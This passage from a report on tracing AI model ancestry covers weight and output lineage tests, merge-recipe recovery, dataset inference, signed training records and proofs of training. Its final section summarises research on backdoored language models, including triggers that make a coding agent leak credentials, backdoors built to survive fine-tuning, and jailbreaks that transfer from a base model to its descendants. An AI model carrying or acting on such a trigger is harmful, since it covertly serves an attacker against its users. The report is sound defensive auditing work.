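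A model's weights are a better guide to its ancestry here than its description, which often resembles a sibling's description more than the ancestor's. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one model with different random seeds, each copy's weights were closer to the ancestor's than to those of the other copies. This is partly because two fine-tuning runs that each move a distance d from the ancestor in unrelated directions end up √2 × d apart, about 41% further from each other than from the ancestor.

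### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured how widely certain weights were spread in each layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unrelated models typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. Curves can correlate just because they follow the same broad trend. For example, if the spread in four layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 1, 3, 2 and 4 in another, the correlation is 0.8. A score of 0.7 would be far more unusual for the cosine between weights, where the unrelated model scored 0.003.

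The result still stands out against the range of 0.3 to 0.7, but that range doesn't show how often an unrelated pair scores above 0.9. If one pair in a thousand did, someone comparing a model with 50 others would have about a 5% chance of finding such a match by luck. The correlation was a good reason to investigate further, ideally with a test that compares individual weights. Huawei denied the derivation, the group's analysis disappeared from its public repository, and no neutral party could rerun it.

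Bin Adil and Aamir mention two disputes from 2024 that outside comparison seems to have settled more decisively. Reflection-70B's promoters presented it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning until people compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. Others showed that the Llama3-V project had copied much of its model from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In all three cases, the check depended on someone with the right skills volunteering to do it.

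### A tool that can decline to answer

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make such checks routine. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 MB of samples instead of the full 15 GB, which takes about two minutes. The sample positions depend on each layer's role and size, so two models of the same shape supply weights from identical positions. The tool compares four signals with those of 37 base models:

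- The curve of how widely the weights are spread in each layer, as in the Pangu analysis.
- Small sets of weights that rescale or shift the values passing through a layer.
- The cosine between the sampled weights.
- The largest singular values of some layers, which summarise how strongly a layer can stretch its input.

A statistical model combines the signals to estimate the probability that the AI model descends from each base. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above, and suggestive but inconclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90. If it can't measure a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence doesn't count as a sign of ancestry. It also prints the range for unrelated models beside each score.

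The benchmark contains 15 models whose publishers had documented their ancestry. The researchers used 13 of them as positive cases and 107 unrelated pairs as negatives. The tool ranked the right base first for all 13 and reported no false matches. The lowest score for a true ancestor was 0.94. The highest score for a wrong one was 0.66, which is in the range where the tool gives no verdict.

The result is promising, but the test was small. The true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3% even with no errors in 107 independent trials, and the true detection rate could be about 80% even with 13 successes out of 13. The researchers fitted the probabilities on artificial examples and advise users to trust the rankings and thresholds more than the exact probabilities.

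The tool didn't identify an ancestor for the other two models. It returned "no match" for SOLAR 10.7B, whose developers enlarged it from 32 layers to 48, because it can't yet align models of different depths. It gave no verdict on the other model, a copy in a quantized format that it doesn't fully support. An auditor therefore can't treat "no match" as proof that a developer trained a model from scratch, especially since the real ancestor may not be among the 37 bases.

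An implosion would mean comparing Base 7B with every model that might descend from it. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models. At two minutes per comparison, checking them all would take one computer 11 years, or a thousand computers about four days. This could recover many edges that publishers left out, but it wouldn't include models whose weights are private.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing approaches often fail to tell models apart in lineage tests. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that weight comparisons can be sensitive to later changes in a model, while comparisons of internal activity can make unrelated models look similar. Their method instead compares how the computation develops inside each model.

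### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merge is the one AI operation that gives each component a true quantity. If a developer averages models with chosen proportions, every weight in the result is the same weighted sum of the corresponding weights in its ancestors:

y = α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₀ + α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Here y is the merged model's weights, x₀ is the shared base model's weights, x₁ and x₂ are the weights of two models fine-tuned from that base, and each α is a proportion. An auditor with all these weights can look for the proportions that most closely reproduce y.

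Solving this directly works badly because the ancestors are so alike. Models fine-tuned from one base often have cosines above 0.99, so very different proportions can fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir get around this by using the fact that the proportions add up to 1. Replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − α₂ − … and moving x₀ to the left gives

y − x₀ = α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The equation now involves only the changes that each fine-tuning run made. Separate runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so their contributions are easier to tell apart.

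Suppose the models have three weights each:

| Model | Weights | Change from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10, 20, 30 | |
| First fine-tuned model | 11, 20, 32 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 10, 22, 29 | 0, 2, −1 |
| Merged model | 10.7, 20.6, 31.1 | 0.7, 0.6, 1.1 |

Only the first fine-tuned model changed the first weight, so its proportion is 0.7. Only the second changed the middle weight, so its proportion is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. These proportions also match the last weight, because 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. They add up to 1, so the base's own proportion is 0.

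In a real model, no set of proportions satisfies every equation exactly, so the tool uses least squares to find the proportions that minimise the sum of the squared errors. It fits about half a million sampled weights for each type of layer. Some merging methods discard part of each model's changes or combine them slightly nonlinearly. These methods add error to the fit but shouldn't bias the proportions much.

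The publisher of Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, had posted the recipe, so the researchers could check their estimates:

| Ancestor | Published proportion | Recovered proportion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

Even with estimates this close, the tool classified the result as ambiguous. It confirms a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the mismatch left by the best single ancestor, and this mixture removed 22%. Adding an irrelevant relative to the list can remove about 25% by chance, so a lower threshold would mislabel some ordinary fine-tuned models as merges. Another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, passed at 78%. Its publisher had used different proportions in different layers, and the estimates for one type of layer had a correlation of 0.999 with the published pattern.

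The auditor has to supply the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch-7B a proportion of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the researchers listed more distant ancestors but left out Monarch-7B, the tool gave one of those ancestors 0.44. That number reflects shared ancestry, so it would be a mistake to enter it in a BOM as an ingredient's proportion.

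When the proportions are right, we can multiply them along a route, just as the factory multiplies quantities along the routes from C to P. If model X makes up 0.6 of model M, and model Z makes up 0.5 of X, then Z makes up 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of M by that route. This works only if every step is a merge, because fine-tuning in between adds changes that belong to none of the ancestors. The result is a share of the weights, and a model that makes up 30% of a merge may contribute much more or less than 30% of its abilities.

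### Why distillation leaves no trace in the weights

A distilled model learns only from another model's outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. A second model that learns to match it might multiply by 1 and then by 6. Both turn an input of 5 into 30, but nothing in the second model's weights shows that it learned from the first.

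Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model with its own random starting weights as independent of the model it learned from. A high p-value is correct by their definition, but an auditor would be wrong to read it as "no derivation edge". A weight test on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model could detect its descent from Qwen but not from R1. A weight test on Olmo 3 could not detect the OpenAI and Alibaba models used in producing its training data.

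### Tests that use only outputs

Customers who can reach a model only through an API can still compare its answers with those of a possible ancestor. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same prompts and count how often each produces the same next token as the other. They also measure how often the tested model matches control models that are not its ancestors. The test reports a link only if the tested model matches the possible ancestor significantly more often than it matches any control.

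Suppose a suspect agrees with the candidate on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The 5-point difference is about four times its standard error of 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The small p-value is evidence that the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles the controls. Unlike the p-values from weights, it doesn't directly test whether the two models share a starting point. Two medical models trained on similar texts could also agree unusually often without sharing one.

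The researchers tested this on two collections totaling more than 600 models. In the table, precision is the share of reported links that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision and recall, 1 to 4 billion weights | Precision and recall, under 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% and 81% | 95% and 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% and 86% | 94% and 68% |
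| 2,000 | 98% and 89% | 92% and 77% |

With more prompts, the test found more of the real links but also produced more false ones, because it began to detect resemblances unrelated to ancestry. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls for the smaller models, precision fell below 10%.

Outputs can be misleading evidence of ancestry. Zhu and colleagues report that Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, had next-token probabilities that differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Fine-tuning for a new task can greatly change a model's outputs while leaving its weights recognisable.

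Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes instead of general agreement, because shared odd errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Their method selects 40 questions from 3,000 multiple-choice questions, choosing ones that the candidate ancestor consistently gets wrong in the same way and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in that way. It then asks the suspected descendant each question four times, with the options in different positions. The score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the candidate's mistake.

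The test covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, and 98 of the pairs were related. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time. At a 1% false positive rate, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs. It did slightly better in a separate test with different system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings.

On the same pairs, Nikolić and colleagues' method ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 55.6% of the time, little better than chance. Much of the problem was the hidden formatting that chat models add around a user's message, which can change the first token of the answer. When the researchers sent plain prompts to every model, the figure rose to 98.8%, slightly above Stemma's 96.5%. Results from tests that used plain prompts may therefore not hold for an auditor who can't control the formatting.

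A 1% false-positive rate is low enough for checking one declared edge, but in an implosion it can produce more false matches than true ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 models descended from a flawed base, Stemma would find about 878 of them and wrongly flag about 990 others. The flagged models could still serve as a shortlist for closer investigation.

Stemma also needs the candidate's token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. The benchmark includes distilled models, but its related pairs share base weights, so it doesn't show whether Stemma could identify the model that wrote a distilled model's training text. Outputs reveal less when there is no particular candidate to test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared short answers from 165 models and assigned a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

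Deliberately altering a model can weaken weight and output tests, so a negative result is weaker evidence when the supplier has a reason to hide an ancestor.

### Testing for a dataset

Dataset edges are harder to check than edges between models. Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the document's words. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains why this is difficult for large language models. One document is a tiny part of the training data, and the model may have seen it only once. The question can also be unclear, because a page the developers never used may closely resemble one they did.

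Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. Suppose a test is right about a single document 51% of the time. Over 10,000 independent documents, it would get about 5,100 right, two standard errors above the 5,000 expected by chance. Over 100,000, the result would be more than six standard errors above chance.

The same arithmetic magnifies small biases. The auditor has to compare the suspected dataset with similar documents that the developer definitely didn't use. If the suspected documents are from 2023 and the comparison documents are from 2025, a model may predict the newer ones less accurately simply because they mention recent events. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that even slight mismatches can increase false positives, and that dataset owners seldom have a suitable comparison set. It proposes generating one artificially.

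Two other methods work without the model's token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on the suspected data and measures how much its answers shift, since the shift tends to be larger for data the model has already seen. This method still needs unseen documents for comparison. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) compares the suspect model's answers with those of reference models trained with and without the dataset, so the result depends on how well the reference models approximate the suspect model. For Clinic 7B, either method might provide evidence that the supplier used a hospital's whole collection of letters, but neither is designed to show whether one patient's letter was among them.

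A much more statistically rigorous test is possible if the original developer kept the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the fact that language models remember recent training documents slightly better than earlier ones. The test measures how well a suspect model predicts each document and checks whether its predictions improve with the document's position in the base model's training run. If the developer shuffled the documents randomly, an unrelated model's predictions won't depend on that order, whatever data it was trained on, so the p-value is exact and needs no comparison set.

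The correlations are only about 0.001 to 0.1, but they become clear over enough documents. In tests of more than 40 models fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families, all but six had a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less. The test can also estimate the probabilities from ordinary text answers, although this may take millions of tokens. The test shows descent from a particular training run, so a model trained from scratch on the same documents in another order would count as unrelated.

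The test also revealed an apparent error in a published record. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, lists its training data as the Pile dataset with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers had used the version with duplicates. If so, an explosion based on the documentation would return the wrong dataset, and an implosion from the version with duplicates would miss the model.

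Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't publish all its training data could disclose the training order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. If an AI BOM included that order, outsiders could test whether later models descend from the base model without seeing the rest of the base model's training data.

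## Signed and provable records of training

Tests on weights and outputs try to recover an edge long after training. Recording the edge during training is easier because the developer knows which weights, data and code are being used. But the developer could lie or make a mistake, so the value of the record depends on the evidence behind it.

### A ladder of evidence

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Clinic 7B came from Base 7B and the clinic letters. The table lists the kinds of evidence they might get, from weakest to strongest. An attestation is a signed statement that a step took particular inputs and produced particular outputs.

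| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned claim | Somebody wrote that the model came from Base 7B | The writer, and anyone who could have edited the text |
| Signed claim | The supplier wrote it, and nobody has altered it since | The supplier |
| Attestation by an observer | A separate party ran or watched the training and recorded the files involved | The observer, and the security of its machines |
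| Attestation from trusted hardware | A particular program ran on a genuine chip with these inputs and outputs | The chip's maker, and whoever checked the program |
| Proof of the computation | The stated data and code yield the stated weights | Nobody for the calculation, but still whoever describes where the inputs came from |

The supplier signs a claim with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the supplier signs a false claim, the signature will still pass this check.

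Most records on model-sharing sites don't get even that far. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes model cards like those on Hugging Face as self-declared, because publishers write them by hand and no cryptographic check or outside party confirms them. Signing the model files would help against takeovers of abandoned names like those by Saraf and Balassiano, because a newcomer couldn't sign with the old publisher's key and a program that checked signatures would reject the new files. The signature still wouldn't show what data went into the model. Generating the record automatically doesn't solve this either. ALOHA, for example, builds AI BOMs for Hugging Face models from the metadata their publishers uploaded, so it repeats any false entries.

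### AIBoMGen: a platform that watches the training

AIBoMGen is a prototype from Ghent University that runs the training itself, so an auditor doesn't have to take the developer's word for what happened. If a hospital used it to adapt an existing X-ray classifier, the job would go like this:

1. The hospital uploads the starting model, the dataset and the settings. It can't send its own code or log in to the machine.
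2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker machine, which trains the model in an isolated container, following a procedure the platform's operators approved in advance.
3. The worker records the software environment and computes a hash of every input and output, including the starting model, the dataset, the trained model and its test results.
4. It lists these hashes in an attestation, using a format called in-toto that links a step's inputs to its outputs, and signs it with the platform's key.
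5. It writes an AI BOM in CycloneDX format that refers to the attestation, signs that as well, and puts everything in storage that only the platform can write to.

An auditor can detect a swapped model by checking both signatures and comparing the hash of the hospital's model with the one in the attestation.

Making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, which added 3% to a 13-second training job and less than 0.2% to a 231-second one. These were tiny jobs on a single computer. Hashing a dataset of several trillion tokens would take much longer, but training on it would also take much longer.

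The guarantee depends on keeping developers' own code off the platform. The platform currently supports only classification and regression on tables and images, and only with the TensorFlow library. Olmo 3's developers, who wrote much of their own training code, couldn't have used it. An attacker who escaped from the container or stole the signing key could also produce false records. The platform doesn't check whether the data is sound, so a poisoned dataset in the right format would be signed just like a clean one.

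Each record covers one training step, but not how the hospital prepared the dataset or what it did with the model afterwards. A model that goes through fine-tuning and then preference training would have two records. An auditor could connect them by matching the output hash in the first with the input hash in the second, but Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatic linking for future work. They also plan to adopt Sigstore and its public log, Rekor, which would make it harder to replace an old record unnoticed.

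### TAIBOM: passing records between organisations

Often one organisation collects the data, another trains the model and a third deploys it. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, describes signed records that these organisations can pass to each other. Every dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of weights gets a record with a hash and a version. The trained system's record refers to the records for its data and code, and the deployed system's record refers to the weights. An auditor can therefore run an explosion from the deployed system and check the signature and hash at each node.

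These checks show that the files haven't changed since somebody signed them, but not that the training used them, because no independent party has to observe the training. Safronov and colleagues say their system assumes that dataset providers and signing authorities are honest. In the ladder's terms, TAIBOM provides a well-organised chain of signed claims covering many steps, while AIBoMGen provides stronger evidence about one step. The two could work together if an observed training job supplied one link in the chain. The paper presents a design without measurements, so TAIBOM's overhead is unknown.

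Two problems remain unsolved. If a signed dataset turns out to be poisoned, all the signatures on it and its descendants stay valid because the files haven't changed, and Safronov and colleagues have yet to work out how to withdraw those signatures. The other problem is that datasets may run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), for which they suggest hashing only a sample of the data. If the sample covers 1% of a dataset's blocks, it has an 8% chance of missing all the poison when an attacker spreads it over 250 random blocks (0.99²⁵⁰), and a 99% chance when the attacker fits it all into one.

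### Proof of training data

A verifier could check the training by repeating it, but this would take as much compute as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a check that takes less compute and named the problem "proof of training data". In their scheme, the trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the dataset, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved throughout the run. The verifier then tests whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints.

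A dishonest trainer might start from the finished weights and invent a history that leads to them. For instance, it could choose convenient starting weights or put the data in an order that pushes the weights the right way. To prevent this, the trainer has to compute the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training documents, and r is a number the trainer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents, and changing one character of one document gives a different seed, which changes both. The trainer therefore commits to a dataset before training begins and can't substitute another later without retraining.

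The verifier next checks every segment, meaning the stretch between two checkpoints. As in Kuditipudi and colleagues' test, this relies on the fact that a model predicts documents best soon after training on them:

memorisation of a document = average error on unseen documents − error on this document

Memorisation of a document should jump at the checkpoint that follows its place in the transcript. If the verifier samples 1% of the documents, these checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

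Finally, the verifier re-runs a few segments. Some are suspicious, because the weights moved unusually far or the memorisation pattern looks wrong, and the verifier can pick others at random. It compares the results using

error = distance between the re-run and reported checkpoints / average distance the two moved from the previous checkpoint

If both moved 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance.

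Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in a training run of 18 segments. They secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The memorisation test missed both additions, because a verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved further than in an honest run, and re-running the segment exposed the difference.

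Random re-runs work well only against widespread cheating. If a re-run always exposes hidden data, re-running three of 18 segments at random would have a 90% chance of catching a trainer who had added data to nine segments, but only a 17% chance if the trainer had added it to one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions, including those that plant a backdoor. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be a small addition to almost any segment.

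The method also can't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training and the trainer can't commit to that data in advance. For Olmo 3 Think, the proof would have to stop one stage before the finished model. The verifier also has to see the data and weights, which many companies would refuse to share.

### Why the same training gives different weights

The verifier needs a tolerance because even an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1,000.8 rounds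 to 1,001.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each long sum into thousands of parts, and different GPUs split it differently, so their results can differ slightly. Developers can usually make training repeatable on one platform, but according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), exact results generally don't carry over to another type of GPU or software version. A re-run on different chips can therefore produce nearly identical weights with a completely different hash. The verifier has to accept a near match, which lets a dishonest trainer hide a small change within the margin.

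One solution is to make every chip do the sums in the same order. *Verde* (2025) presents a library called RepOps that does this for common training operations. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead leaves the training software unchanged and simulates the GPU afterwards. It exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications from Nvidia's chips on ordinary processors, provided the auditor knew which GPU had been used. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but an exact re-run must also reproduce the order of the data and the way GPUs combine their results.

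*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used RepOps to pre-train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. It also fixed the order of the data and of communication between GPUs, so anyone can replay any step on a single computer and get exactly the same bits. The dataset and code are public, along with a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Even one undeclared document would change the hash of the step that used it, so anyone who replayed that step from the published data would find a mismatch. Requiring an exact match thus closes the gap that the tolerance leaves in Choi and colleagues' method, as long as somebody replays the step.

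The run had 80,957 steps, and most took about 28 seconds on 48 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. At the same efficiency, one H100 would need more than three years to replay the whole run, or about a day and a half for each stretch between checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the audit. Somebody would have to assign the 810 stretches, because if 810 volunteers each picked one at random, about 37% of the stretches would go unchecked.

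The method also slows training. With hashing switched off, training was about five times slower than with an optimised version of PyTorch, the standard software, so a two-month run would take ten months. Partly because of the slowdown, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much data as the similar OLMo 2 1B, and its average test score was lower, at 25.4 against 31.9. Few companies would accept such slow training for their largest models, but the method could suit a small model for a regulated use.

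*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs much less computation. A program running beside the training adds a signed entry to a chain for every update, with short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It also replays randomly chosen updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. If it replayed 1% of updates, it would miss a single false one 99% of the time, but it would miss all of 300 false ones only 5% of the time. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the reference run for a 2-billion-weight model, it slowed training by at most 19%.

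The chain of entries also supports implosion. When the developer has disclosed the training data, an auditor can get evidence that a particular document was or wasn't in it. However, the fast version of the method relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the computer.

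### Trusted hardware

Special hardware could protect such a program better. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps a program isolated from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it ran. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two systems that use one. Atlas records training steps inside Intel's version, TDX, and Laminator produces signed "property cards" about a model's training and behaviour. A third system, AICert, uses a security chip that measures which software a computer started with. AICert ties the settings, dataset hashes and final weights of a fine-tuning run to that measurement.

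With this hardware, the auditor doesn't need to trust the company that owns the computer, which is useful when a supplier trains a model in its own data centre. The auditor must still trust the chip's maker and inspect the program, because the chip will sign a truthful statement even about a program that secretly adds data. Vandendriessche and colleagues also note that such chips have a history of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by observing effects such as the chip's timing. They built AIBoMGen without trusted hardware to avoid the cost and the dependence on particular chips, but their design allows for adding it later. Adding it could let developers run more of their own code on the platform.

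### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. A supplier could prove that Clinic 7B was trained on a particular set of letters while keeping the letters and the weights secret. It would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the data and weights without disclosing them, and then prove statements about the data and weights it committed to.

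The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it takes many steps that depend on one another and often involves randomness. An early system, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), worked on a small network. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps in the training of adapters for much larger language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the resources required by another system, Kaizen, and concludes that proving the full training of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. The system it presents proves something other than full training.

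| System | What one proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step on 64 examples | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One step of adapter training on one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 5 to 13 minutes, including commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | A test score, without any training | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

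Checking a proof is quick, taking an auditor less than four seconds with zkLoRA, but producing proofs for a full training run is slow because the run has so many steps. If a supplier trained an adapter for the smallest of Liao and colleagues' models on 10,000 letters, one at a time, producing the proofs would take about 32 days. Open-1B's run had 80,957 steps, and proving that many at Kaizen's speed would take more than two years, even for VGG-11.

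zkLLMPoT (the "PoT" stands for "proof of training") proves how well a model does on an auditor's test, not what it was trained on. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves how well those weights did on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The proof is useful evidence of the model's abilities, but it creates no edge to any dataset or base model, so an AI BOM shouldn't list it as proof of ancestry.

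Other researchers try to keep the link to the data without proving every step of training. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset through signed metadata and a commitment to the weights. An auditor would still want to know what stops the trainer from using other data as well. ZkAudit, which the survey describes, does prove the training, and auditors can then ask for further calculations on what the company committed to. This could allow an implosion without anyone having to publish a dataset, because an investigator could ask each developer to prove whether its training data included a poisoned file. For now, the initial proof takes too much computation for this to work with large models.

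### Starting from an unrecorded base

All these methods take some starting point as given. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check fine-tuning that a company does on its own servers, and assumes the hash of the initial model is already "known and trusted". Liu and Sharma's verifier also needs the complete initial state. This is easy to provide when a developer trains a model from scratch, because anyone can regenerate the random initial weights from the seed. But when a supplier fine-tunes Base 7B, the starting point is another company's finished model.

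The supplier of Clinic 7B could therefore have perfect evidence that it trained Base 7B on the clinic letters and nothing else, while Base 7B's own training data remained unknown. Signing the later steps doesn't fill that gap, and the maker of Base 7B can't fill it by training again, since a new run would almost certainly end with different weights. If the maker kept the checkpoints and the data in order, it could let a verifier re-run some segments of training and check that the results match within a tolerance. If it kept only the order of the data, Kuditipudi and colleagues' test could still connect the model to that training run. If it kept neither, Base 7B remains an undisclosed ancestor.

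A record of training can also leave out how the datasets were made. Open-1B has no base model, and anyone can replay its pre-training exactly, but classifiers had already filtered the pages in two of its four data sources. The replay starts after that filtering, so it can't show how the classifiers were trained to select pages.

This objection is decisive for an explosion, which has to stop at Base 7B, but much weaker for an implosion. An honest signed record for any descendant lists the base's hash, so if somebody finds a backdoor in Base 7B two years from now, investigators can find the descendants that have such records without knowing how the backdoor got there. They will still miss descendants whose makers kept no records.

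The gap can also shrink as developers replace old base models, if they keep records for the new ones. Exact replay probably takes too much compute for the largest models, but hashing the data, code and checkpoints and signing the list takes very little by comparison. Developers can do that now and decide later whom to show the list to. If they wait until an auditor asks, they may no longer have the files.

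## What a fault in one component implies for the models built on it

Every lamp with a cracked screw is faulty, but a model descended from Base 7B may have lost its ancestor's fault during further training. A licence condition, however, still applies no matter how long that training lasts. The conclusions an auditor can draw from an implosion therefore depend on what is wrong with the ancestor.

### Backdoors after further training

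Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured what happens when a developer unknowingly builds on a poisoned model. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen programming models, so that a trigger made the model issue a command that leaked credentials. Then, as an honest developer would, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of programming work and applied reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 test cases.

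| Model size | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for almost all of the repair, and reinforcement learning added very little. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase is only six cases, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

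An attacker can often try more than once, so a 7% success rate is still a risk. If attempts were independent, ten tries would have a 52% chance of at least one success at a 7% rate, and an 89% chance at a 20% rate. Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault, because the models never issued the command in 100 matching cases without the trigger.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive further training. When Zhan and colleagues did this before handing the model over, the trigger still worked 76% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model after both stages of training, and 22% and 36% of the time in the other two. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, the persistence of two ordinary backdoors fell below 30%, and often to zero in larger models, while that of a backdoor designed to last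 stayed at 99% to 100%. However, the sturdier backdoor's success rate fell to 67% when the researchers updated the whole model on the new tasks alone.

The kind of later training matters too. Souly and colleagues gave poisoned models alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor without removing it, and in a Pythia model the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The attack's purpose can matter as well. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data in four ways. Three of the effects survived later training as a chatbot, but the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests didn't.

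So an auditor who learns that Base 7B has a backdoor can't conclude that Clinic 7B has it, or that fine-tuning on clinic letters has removed it.

### Weaknesses and safeguards

Most weaknesses are accidental, such as susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. Naming the base model therefore helps attackers somewhat, although anyone who can compare outputs may be able to identify it anyway.

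Models don't inherit good properties any more reliably than faults. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared seven public fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model with Meta's own instruction-tuned version. On tests of harmful requests, one scored 14 points lower than Meta's version and another 6 points higher, with an average drop of about 3 points. On tests of help with cyberattacks, the results ranged from 30 points worse to 16 points better. The sample wasn't random, since the researchers deliberately included some models that people had made less safe, but the results still show that a safety test of the base model can't replace testing the models built on it.

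### What a distilled model inherits

In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher. A fault can reach the new model from the teacher or from the prompts in the training data. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in *Inherited or Learned?*. They gave teachers from three model families a harmless backdoor that triggered a fixed refusal whenever a rare string appeared, then distilled each teacher into a smaller model, the student. Of the 3,000 training prompts, 150 contained the string. For comparison, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using the fixed refusal as the answer to those 150 prompts and human-written answers for the rest.

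They scored each model by its selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with six similar strings

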